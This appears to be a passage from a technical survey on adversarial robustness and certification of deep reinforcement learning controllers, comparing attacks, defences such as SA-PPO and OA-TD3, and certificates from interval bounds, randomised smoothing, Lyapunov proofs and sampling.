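Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, made the search smaller. Their learned adversary picks a target action for the robot, and a separate calculation uses the policy's weights to find a false reading that pushes the policy towards that action. On the four-legged ant, this means the adversary chooses 8 numbers per step instead of 111.

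The table shows the average return of SA-PPO networks over 50 episodes, as Sun and colleagues report it:

| Robot | No attack | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary (2021) | Sun and colleagues' attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Walker | 4,487 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| Ant | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |

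On the hopper, the 2021 adversary's improvement over Robust Sarsa may be noise, because it is smaller than its standard error of about 112. Sun and colleagues' attack is clearly stronger than Robust Sarsa there. The largest change is on the ant, where a network that kept 80 per cent of its return under the best attack of 2020 ended up with a negative score.

The 2020 hopper may not be the network in the table. Their scores without an attack are almost identical, but under random noise the first still scored 3,709 while the second fell to 2,710. Comparisons within the table are therefore the safest.

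SA-PPO did make the policies more robust. Under Sun and colleagues' attack, an ordinary PPO hopper earned 160 and an ordinary ant −2,580.

### What a failed attack leaves open

The SA-PPO hopper's average reward fell to 856 under attack, with a standard error of only about 3. A claim that this hopper averages at least 1,000 under any false readings within the limit would therefore be false, whether or not the adversary was optimal and however the tester found it. The result does not affect theorems about the exact optimum, and re-testing a newly trained hopper would not settle the claim about this one.

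A failed attack does not prove that a policy is robust, because the measured return is only an upper bound on the worst case, and a different search may lower it. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) trained a walker with the SA-PPO penalty, and it earned 4,323 without an attack. It still earned 4,101 under the 2021 attack and 3,967 under Sun and colleagues' attack when both adversaries were trained with PPO, as in the original papers. When they trained the same two kinds of adversary with SAC instead, the walker's return fell to 293 and 281.

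SAC doesn't always produce the stronger attack. On the hopper trained with the same penalty, the 2021 attack left a score of 3,686 when the attacker was trained with SAC and 1,528 when it was trained with PPO. A tester who used only one of the two algorithms would have badly misjudged one of these robots.

Checking that an attack works on an undefended network catches a broken attack, but it isn't enough to justify trusting the attack's failure on a defended one. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained 432 versions of Sun and colleagues' attack, each with different training settings, against six defences. The strongest 5 per cent of settings against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5 per cent against another. An attacker tuned on one network may therefore be weak against the next, so they recommend tuning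 afresh for each defence. Their tests used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, while earlier work typically used 30 to 200.

Reported worst scores on the walker vary widely for WocaR, a defence that trains an extra critic to estimate worst-case values. Nakanishi and colleagues found 3,791, *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports 1,064, and Andam and colleagues found 185. Different searches probably explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because the networks and training settings also differed.

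A more thorough search sometimes confirms the earlier ranking of policies. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) repeats a gradient-based attack from five random starting points and keeps the lowest success rate for each policy. At the larger of two disturbance limits, the undefended policy succeeded 42.5 per cent of the time and the two defended policies succeeded 68.3 and 75.8 per cent of the time, in the same order as before.

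### Training against a learned adversary

The 2021 paper also trains the policy against a learned adversary, using ATLA, which alternates between improving the two. The strongest version adds the SA-PPO penalty and gives the policy a memory, since past readings help it work out its true state. On the half-cheetah task, this version scored at least 4,806 under every attack in that paper, compared with 3,028 for SA-PPO. Under Sun and colleagues' attack, the two scored 2,576 and 2,512, so almost all of the apparent advantage came from the choice of attacks.

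Sun and colleagues then alternated between training the agent and training their own adversary. The resulting hopper agent earned a reward of 2,521 under a new attack of the same kind, about twice ATLA's 1,232. But the older 2021 attack reduced its reward to 1,529.

That last result shows why this kind of training doesn't solve the max–min problem. At a solution, no other permitted adversary can push the return lower. Here an older adversary lowered it by almost another 1,000 points. The policy had become good at resisting one search method, but the objective takes the minimum over every permitted adversary, including those that method tends to miss.

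Sun and colleagues rank defences by average return across attacks. On the hopper, their new defence also scores highest when each defence is judged by its most damaging attack, so the ranking stands in this case. In general, though, adding weak attacks to the evaluation raises the average without making the network any safer.

### Disturbed actions

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies an adversary that adds a bounded disturbance to the robot's action. This is closer to the original theory than false readings, which don't change the dynamics. The disturbance changes the probabilities of the next state, and the adversary can choose it separately for each state, so this is a robust MDP with an s-rectangular uncertainty set.

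An exact version of the method has been proved to converge to the robust optimum. The neural version, OA-TD3, trains one critic on ordinary returns and another on worst-case returns, then updates the policy using a mixture of the two. For the re-test, each policy was frozen and a new worst-case critic was trained for it, which then picked the disturbances.

| Robot | OA-TD3, no disturbance | OA-TD3, random | OA-TD3, targeted | Older defence, targeted | TD3, targeted |
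| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 6,228 | 5,793 | 2,853 | 56 | 719 |
| Walker | 4,725 | 4,713 | 1,172 | 1,070 | 740 |
| Hopper | 3,618 | 3,433 | 914 | 806 | 621 |
| Half-cheetah | 12,088 | 11,036 | 3,228 | 676 | 2,941 |

The older defence is either NR-MDP, which did poorly in the RRLS benchmark, or a close relative of it, whichever did better. On the ant and half-cheetah, it did worse under attack than TD3 with no defence. OA-TD3 has the highest score on every robot, but it lost about half its return on the ant and about three quarters on the others. Its lead over TD3 exceeds two standard errors only on the ant.

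A weaker re-test would have made the OA-TD3 walker look more robust. When Nie and colleagues chose the disturbances with an ordinary critic, which assumes no further disturbances, the walker kept 4,006, or 85 per cent, of its return. When they used the worst-case critic, it kept 25 per cent. That critic is an approximation and closely resembles the one OA-TD3 trains with, so a different kind of adversary might reduce the return further.

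Newer defences against false readings have a mixed record as well. Nakanishi and colleagues' VALT methods train against an adversary derived from the policy's own critic. In their tests, the better version's score fell from 6,027 without attack to 4,647 under the worst attack on the half-cheetah, and from 6,719 to 2,757 on the ant. Andam and colleagues' method, Advis, estimates worst-case returns by reweighting ordinary training episodes. Its worst scores were the best of six methods on all three robots they tested, with 4,111 on the half-cheetah, 2,155 on the walker and 1,569 on the hopper, but its unattacked score on the hopper, 2,600, was the lowest of the six. They also chose training settings using the same full set of attacks that produced the final scores, which biases those scores upward.

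### Attacks and natural disturbances

An engineer might object that these tests don't resemble conditions in a factory, where sensor noise doesn't depend on the network's weights and is very unlikely to produce the most harmful reading a thousand times in a row. If an attack needed each of the hopper's 11 readings to fall in a particular tenth of its permitted range, independent random noise would produce the right combination about once in 100 billion steps. The measurements also support this objection. Random disturbances lowered the OA-TD3 walker's score of 4,725 by 12 points, while targeted ones lowered it by more than 3,500.

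Some attacks are also too strong to be informative. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an attack may make the task unsolvable even for the best policy adapted to it. A low score then reflects the size of the disturbance, not a fault in the network. Training against such attacks can also lower performance, as the older defence in the table suggests. With no disturbance, its half-cheetah earned 1,461, while TD3's earned 9,745.

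A collapse under attack disproves a claim of robustness to every disturbance up to the limit, however unlikely the harmful ones are. It does not predict that a plasma controller or a factory arm on a closed network will fail in operation. The honest response is to claim robustness only to disturbances the plant could produce, then search those for the worst case.

Random noise is a poor substitute for that search because natural errors are often correlated and long-lasting. A pressure gauge that has drifted may read 3 per cent high for weeks. Independent noise almost never produces such a pattern. An adversary restricted to constant offsets could find the most harmful combination by adjusting one number per sensor. Similar restricted searches could cover slow wear, delays or a load that shifts during a movement.

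Changes to the environment can sharply lower an agent's score even when no adversary chooses them. Wang and Liu (2025, *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*) trained agents to play a cooking game, then placed up to three extra items, such as an onion on an empty counter, before play began. In one kitchen, random placements cut the average score from 550 to 24, and deliberately chosen ones cut it to 5. With RADIAL, a defence designed for small errors in observations, the score fell from 304 to 40 under random placements. With the better version of Wang and Liu's own defence, which trains on altered kitchens, it fell from 759 to 468 under random placements and to 289 under chosen ones.

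The full attack is the right test when someone could tamper with the sensor signals, for example when a plant's controller receives them over a shared network. Keeping the policy's weights secret would block Sun and colleagues' attack in its standard form, but the 2021 adversary works without them because it learns by running the policy and observing the rewards.

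## Certificates computed for one trained network

Attacking a trained network gives an upper bound on its worst-case return. A lower bound requires a calculation that covers every case. Such calculations are possible because a trained network has fixed weights and uses only additions, multiplications and a few simple functions, whatever objective it was trained on. The methods differ greatly in what they bound, and few bound the return.

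### Bounds on a network's output

Interval bound propagation pushes a whole range of inputs through the network, one layer at a time. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, describe each range by its centre c and its radius r. A layer with weights W and constants b turns them into

$$c'=Wc+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

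where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.

Suppose a controller reads one number x, the lean of a pole, and pushes with a force of

$$u=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The sensor shows 0.5 and may be off by up to 0.2, so the true lean is between 0.3 and 0.7.

- The first neuron's input has centre 2 and radius 0.4, so its output lies between 1.6 and 2.4.
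- The second neuron's input has centre 0 and radius 0.4. ReLU cuts off the negative half, which leaves an output between 0 and 0.4.
- The push is therefore at least 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 and at most 2.4 − 0 = 2.4.

This proof covers infinitely many readings, but its bounds are loose because the push actually ranges only from 1.6 to 2. The lower bound of 1.2 combines two outputs that occur at different leans, the first neuron's lowest at 0.3 and the second neuron's highest at 0.7.

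Splitting the range helps. The half from 0.3 to 0.5 gives a push between 1.6 and 2, and the other half gives one between 1.6 and 2.4, so the lower bound is now exact. Another remedy is to carry formulas in x instead of plain ranges, as the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN does. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain the step for ReLU. When its input z lies between −0.4 and 0.4, its output lies above the line z and below the line (z + 0.4)/2. Substituting z = 2x − 1 gives

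$$x+1.3\ \le\ u\ \le\ 2$$

and for leans between 0.3 and 0.7 this is the exact range of 1.6 to 2. In larger networks some slack remains, and the verifier then splits the inputs as well.

An output bound covers one reading at one moment. It doesn't show where the push sends the pole.

### Choosing actions by guaranteed values

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) presents CARRL, a layer added around a trained network that estimates the value of each available action. CARRL assumes that each sensor reading is within a known distance of the truth. It computes a lower bound on the network's value estimate for each action over all the states consistent with the reading, then takes the action with the highest lower bound.

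Suppose a vehicle can steer or brake. At the observed reading, the learned values are 90 for steering and 85 for braking, so an ordinary agent steers. Across all possible true states, the learned value lies between 70 and 95 for steering and between 80 and 88 for braking, so CARRL brakes because braking has the higher lower bound. It also returns a certificate, the highest upper bound minus the chosen action's lower bound, which is 95 − 80 = 15. In the true state, the learned value of braking is therefore at most 15 below that of the best action.

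In simulated pedestrian avoidance and cart-pole balancing, this rule recovered much of the performance that the ordinary policy lost when its readings were disturbed. The calculation is sound, but it applies to learned values, and two gaps separate these from the real return.

The learned values may be wrong. Everett and colleagues assume that training has converged to the optimal value function, but deep RL can't support that assumption. If the network assigns braking a value of 80 or more on a road where braking leads to a skid, CARRL will correctly compute a lower bound on the network's incorrect value.

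The other problem remains even if the values are exactly right. An optimal value assumes that the agent acts optimally from the next step onwards, but the next reading may be false too. If the certified gap is at most c at every step, the total loss is at most c/(1 − γ). For a gap of 15 at γ = 0.99, this bound is 1,500, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 100. Guaranteeing a total loss of at most 10 this way would require a gap of at most 0.1 at every step.

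For normally distributed sensor noise, Everett and colleagues suggest setting the error limit at two standard deviations, to cover the worst outcome with 95 per cent confidence. That figure is right for a single reading, but the cart and pole has four, and if their errors are independent, all four stay within the limit on only 83 per cent of steps.

### Bounds on a whole episode

Bounding a return requires following the loop from state to action to next state over many steps. One method starts with a box of states, uses the controller and the system model to compute a new box containing every possible next state, and repeats. Adding up the lowest reward in each box gives a lower bound on the return.

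The boxes tend to grow at each step. With the equilibrium controller for the linear system described earlier and no disturbance, the next state is 2.7x − 2.47x, or 0.23x, so the state shrinks quickly. Plain intervals bound the two terms separately. From a state between −1 and 1, they give ±2.7 and ±2.47, which add up to ±5.17. After five steps the box reaches ±3,700, while the real state is within 0.001 of zero. Keeping the bounds as formulas in x removes the problem here because the controller and system are both linear. With a neural controller and a nonlinear robot, the formulas' bounds loosen slightly at each step, and an episode may have a thousand steps.

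CAROL addresses this for deep RL. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (2023) presents it as the first RL framework with certificates for whole episodes. CAROL combines a learned model of the environment with abstract interpretation, which means running a program on sets of values instead of single values. Interval propagation is the simplest form of abstract interpretation. The disturbances are false observations, as in most of the attacks on the hopper. The tests covered four continuous-control tasks.

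A certified return from such a method is a lower bound for the policy in the learned model. It carries over to the real system only if the sets are wide enough to include the model's errors. As with a critic, a small average error at sampled states isn't enough to show that they are. The paper reports that results varied because each certificate rested on a single learned model, and suggests using several models. It also assumes that the environment's randomness is the same in every state, which would exclude a floor that is slippery only in places. It warns that its interpreter may be too imprecise and that a more precise one may not scale.

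CAROL comes closest to certifying a deep policy's return, but it leaves uncertainty about the dynamics, the kind that defines a robust MDP, to future work.

### Certificates from added noise

Randomised smoothing needs no model. The agent adds random noise to every observation before passing it to the network, and the certificate applies to this noisy agent. If an adversary also shifts the observations slightly, the shift is hard to tell apart from the noise, so it can't change the distribution of outcomes by much.

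Let B be the total size of the adversary's shifts over an episode, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. If the agent succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks it, then under any attack of size B it succeeds with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The same formula was already known for image classifiers. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, had to prove that it survives an adversary who watches the episode unfold and adapts. They also show that nobody can improve the certificate without restrictive assumptions about the task. In their experiments, the smoothed policies earned more total reward in the worst case than an undefended policy.

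With p = 0.95, σ = 0.2 and shifts of 0.01 at each of 200 steps, B is 0.14 and the certified success rate is 83 per cent. Over 1,000 steps the certified rate falls to 53 per cent. The attacks on the hopper in the previous section were far larger, with B as high as 7.9 over 1,000 steps. Certifying even a 50 per cent success rate at that B, with p = 0.95, would require noise with a standard deviation of nearly 5. The hopper's sensor readings typically vary by only about 1, so it could not balance with that much noise.

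Repeating the calculation for many reward thresholds gives a bound on the average total reward. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds that average directly by optimisation, and *CROP* (2021) bounds a chosen percentile of the total reward.

The probability p is estimated from many runs of the noisy agent, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence. It also assumes that the deployed system behaves like the one in those runs. If the floor is more slippery than in the simulator, p has a different value, which those runs did not estimate.

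### Proofs of stability

When a controller has to hold a system at one point, such as keeping a drone hovering, control engineers often ask for stability instead of return. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which assigns each state a number that is zero at the balance point, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. If V keeps falling towards zero, the system has to approach the balance point. The quadratic 65x² played a similar role in the hand check for a linear controller.

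A decrease throughout some box of states isn't enough, because the system could leave the box while V falls. Let g(x) be the state that follows x under the controller. Li and colleagues' tutorial therefore asks the verifier to prove that every state x in the box B satisfies

$$V(x)\ge\rho\qquad\text{or}\qquad V(g(x))\le(1-\kappa)\,V(x)\ \text{ and }\ g(x)\in B$$

for some positive numbers ρ and κ. Every start with V below ρ then leads to the balance point. These starts form a certified part of the region of attraction, the set of all states from which the system recovers.

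As an example, let the next state be 1.5x − u, so that without control the state grows without bound. The controller sets u = x, limited to between −1 and 1, which two ReLU neurons can compute. Take V(x) = |x|. When |x| is at most 1, each step halves V. When x is between 1 and 2, the next state is 1.5x − 1, which is smaller than x, so V still decreases. At 2 the state stays the same, and beyond 2 it grows without bound. Convergence to 0 can therefore be proved for all |x| up to 1.9, but not for all |x| up to 2.1.

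The verifier isn't given this information in advance. On the piece from 1.8 to 1.9, plain intervals give a next state of at most 1.85 and a current state of at least 1.8, so they can't rule out an increase. Cutting the piece at 1.85 and 1.875 rules out an increase, because in each of the three parts the highest next state is below the lowest current one. Bounds that keep the formula in x rule it out without any cuts, since the change is 0.5x − 1, which is at most −0.05 on this piece. Alpha-beta-CROWN first uses gradient search to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes bounds for the whole box and then splits whatever remains undecided, processing tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

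Pieces that touch the balance point are hard to verify because, on a piece from 0 to w, intervals allow a next state of 0.5w alongside a current state of 0, however small w is. Most tools therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the balance point. Ledesma Martin and Pauli point out that the proof then no longer establishes convergence to the point itself, though under some conditions the system still ends up close to it. A linear check at the balance point can cover the omitted neighbourhood. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) combines this check with a verifier for the rest of the region, for a magnetically levitated ball with three state variables.

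None of this involves the reward. Bounding the total cost would require the stronger condition from the hand check, that V falls at each step by at least that step's cost.

### Disturbances and the largest systems verified

The proofs above assume exact dynamics. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) require V to decrease under every disturbance up to a known size, even one that changes from moment to moment. This condition can hold outside a small ball around the equilibrium, and it guarantees that the system enters a small region and stays there. This worst-case guarantee for a neural controller holds against the stronger of the two adversaries in the theory.

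The disturbances are tiny, however. Their drone withstands a sideways acceleration of 0.003 metres per second squared, or 0.03 per cent of gravity, and their robot arm withstands a vertical force of 0.025 newtons on a joint that already supports 4.9 newtons. Kim and Sreenath, by comparison, tested their drone with at least double the load.

The table lists some of the largest recent proofs, from Wei and colleagues, *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), and *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026).

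| System | State variables | Neural controller | What the proof covers | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart and pole (Li and colleagues, 2025) | 4 | Yes | Reaches a small region | 21 hours |
| Drone in a vertical plane (Li and colleagues, 2025) | 6 | Yes | Never leaves one set | 58 hours |
| Drone in a vertical plane (Wei and colleagues) | 6 | Yes | V falls despite wind | 5 to 8 minutes |
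| Four-joint arm (Wei and colleagues) | 8 | Yes | V falls despite a vertical force | 5.1 to 9.5 hours |
| Two-link arm (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 4 | Yes | Reaches the balance point, except for a tiny excluded cube | 53 minutes, including training V |
| Epidemic in ten linked populations (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 10 | No | Dies out, with the same exception | 77 seconds, including training V |

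As of the end of 2026, certificates for neural controllers seem to be limited to systems with about eight state variables. The epidemic model has more state variables but no neural controller.

Wei and colleagues also verified a cart and pole, in under 20 seconds with their smallest networks, while Li and colleagues took 21 hours. The times aren't directly comparable, because Wei and colleagues certified about 5 per cent of a small box of states, and the region Li and colleagues certified has roughly 600 times the volume.

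Verification takes far more computation as state variables are added, because cutting each variable into ten slices gives 10,000 pieces for four variables and 100 million for eight. Clever bounds reduce the number of pieces, but probably no general method avoids the growth. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) notes that deciding whether a system with a neural controller is stable is NP-hard in general, even if the network has a single neuron. Similarly, Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a given V built from ReLU neurons is co-NP-complete.

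Such a V is made of flat pieces, so their tool, Hyperlyve, lists the regions where V is linear and checks each one separately. It only has to check a region's corners to show that V is positive there, and bound the system's own motion to show that V falls, since the slope of V is constant within the region. The two-link arm needed about 3,000 regions. Checking its finished V took 143 seconds, while alpha-beta-CROWN and another verifier timed out after an hour.

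One of the rejected candidates for that arm shows why a full proof is worth the trouble. It violated the conditions in a single region, and alpha-beta-CROWN took 53 minutes to find the violation. Li and colleagues had a similar experience with a drone of 12 state variables, which was too large to verify. More than a million simulated flights from their estimated region all converged, yet longer gradient searches often still found states where V failed to fall. (A bad V doesn't mean a bad controller, and this one may be perfectly stable.)

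Another reason these certificates can't cover the walking robots in the benchmarks is that Hyperlyve, like Wei and colleagues, assumes the system's motion changes smoothly with its state. That assumption fails when a foot strikes the ground.

Every proof also depends on the equations given to the verifier. In one benchmark from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the drone's dynamics are a small neural network trained to imitate a drone. A proof about that network applies to a real drone only if someone also bounds the difference between the two, much as a robust MDP's guarantee requires the real system to lie in the uncertainty set. An unknown but constant mass can be treated as a state variable that never changes, which adds a dimension to the problem. Even a correct verifier can be given the wrong statement to prove. Li and colleagues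 report that two earlier methods allowed controllers that didn't keep the system still at the supposed balance point, which made the methods' convergence guarantees unsound.

### Statistical bounds

Sampling works for systems of any size. Draw 1,000 models independently from a distribution, run the finished network once in each, and suppose it never fails. If the true failure rate were q, a clean record would have probability (1 − q) to the power 1,000. This is below 5 per cent unless

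$$q\ \le\ 1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.003$$

so with 95 per cent confidence the network fails in less than 0.3 per cent of draws. The same argument works for returns. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 99.7 per cent of future runs earn no less than the lowest of the 1,000 measured returns.

The calculation does not use the number of states, the network's weights or the equations of motion, so it applies to a humanoid as easily as to a pendulum. It would also apply to a real machine if it were practical to run the required trials.

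But this certificate only bounds the share of the distribution on which the policy may fail, so it doesn't guarantee a return under the worst model. Suppose floor friction is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1 to 4, and the robot always falls when it is below 0.105, which is 0.13 per cent of the range. There is a 28 per cent chance that 1,000 draws all miss that region, even though the worst-case return is that of a fallen robot. More draws without a fall lower the bound but never bring it to zero. Getting it below 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000 such draws, and an adversary who can choose the friction could still pick a value that makes the robot fall.

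The bound depends on two conditions that are easy to break. The sampled models have to follow the distribution that the deployed machine will meet, and a particular factory with an oily floor isn't a random draw. The network also has to be fixed before testing begins. If an engineer tests ten checkpoints on 1,000 models each and keeps one that had no failures, the simple correction for ten attempts raises the bound from 0.3 to 0.53 per cent.

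*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) extends this idea to MDPs whose transition probabilities depend on unknown parameters, such as wind strength. The parameters vary between environments according to an unknown distribution. The method samples environments but can't observe any of them exactly, so it learns a range for each transition probability from data. This gives a robust MDP for each sampled environment, and the method uses the worst case over the ranges. Scenario optimisation then combines both kinds of uncertainty into one guarantee that, with high confidence, the policy reaches a stated performance in all but a stated share of new environments.

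The framework lets the user accept more risk in exchange for a higher guaranteed return. If the policy is fixed and its returns in 1,000 environments are known exactly, the lowest return is a lower bound for all but 0.3 per cent of new environments. Using the eleventh-lowest return instead gives a higher bound, but it may fail in up to 1.7 per cent of new environments.

*Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the same sampled environments to choose a policy and to certify it, so the policy may fit them too closely. The paper measures this risk by counting support constraints, which are the sampled environments that determined the solution. If there are only a few, the others serve almost as fresh tests. Later work on factored MDPs by Schnitzer and colleagues, the source of the aircraft problem mentioned earlier, speeds up the underlying robust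 calculations. These methods calculate with tables, so a neural policy for a walking robot would have to rely on plain sampling.

### Comparing the certificates

| Method | Disturbances covered | Duration | What must be trusted | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everett and colleagues' action choice | False readings | One step | The learned values | Small gaps add up over time |
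| CAROL | False readings | One episode | The learned model | Slack grows with each step |
| Policy smoothing | False readings | One episode | The test environment | Needs heavy noise in long episodes |
| Lyapunov proof | Bounded forces, if included | Unlimited | The equations of motion | About eight state variables |
| Random sampling | Whatever the distribution includes | One episode | The distribution | Says nothing about the worst model |

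Only the Lyapunov proofs cover a worst case over changes in the dynamics, and they work only for small systems and tiny disturbances. For a network as large as those in the benchmarks, sampling is the only method an engineer could use now. It suits the factory arm reasonably well, since loads arrive from some distribution, but is a poor fit for a plant under attack.

### Whether robust training helps

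Robust training might make certificates easier to obtain, but the evidence concerns a different kind of training. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) prepares the controller and V for verification by splitting the state space during training, as the verifier will later do. Compared with the earlier method of *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), it cut the verification time for a drone in a vertical plane from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds and certified a region 16 times larger. For a drone that has to infer its position from laser distance readings, for which the earlier paper had produced the first such certificate, the verification time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8. Training often took longer than with the earlier method.

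Less sensitive networks are also faster to verify. Wei and colleagues limit how fast V can change with the state. When they halved the limit, verification time fell from 506 to 292 seconds for the drone and from 9.5 to 5.1 hours for the arm.

By the same reasoning, the SA-PPO penalty should help with output bounds, because it discourages large changes in the action when a reading changes slightly. M2TD3 trains against the worst friction or mass, which does not discourage such changes. The policy may even need to react more sharply to cope with a slippery floor. Nobody seems to have compared verification times for networks trained on the max–min objective and networks trained ordinarily, so this remains a guess.

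Most of the verified controllers didn't come from reward-based training. Wei and colleagues start with copies of a classical linear controller, as do Ledesma Martin and Pauli. Both groups then adjust the controller and V together until the proof succeeds. A controller can also be easy to certify but perform badly. The network with the tightest output bounds ignores its inputs and lets the pole fall.
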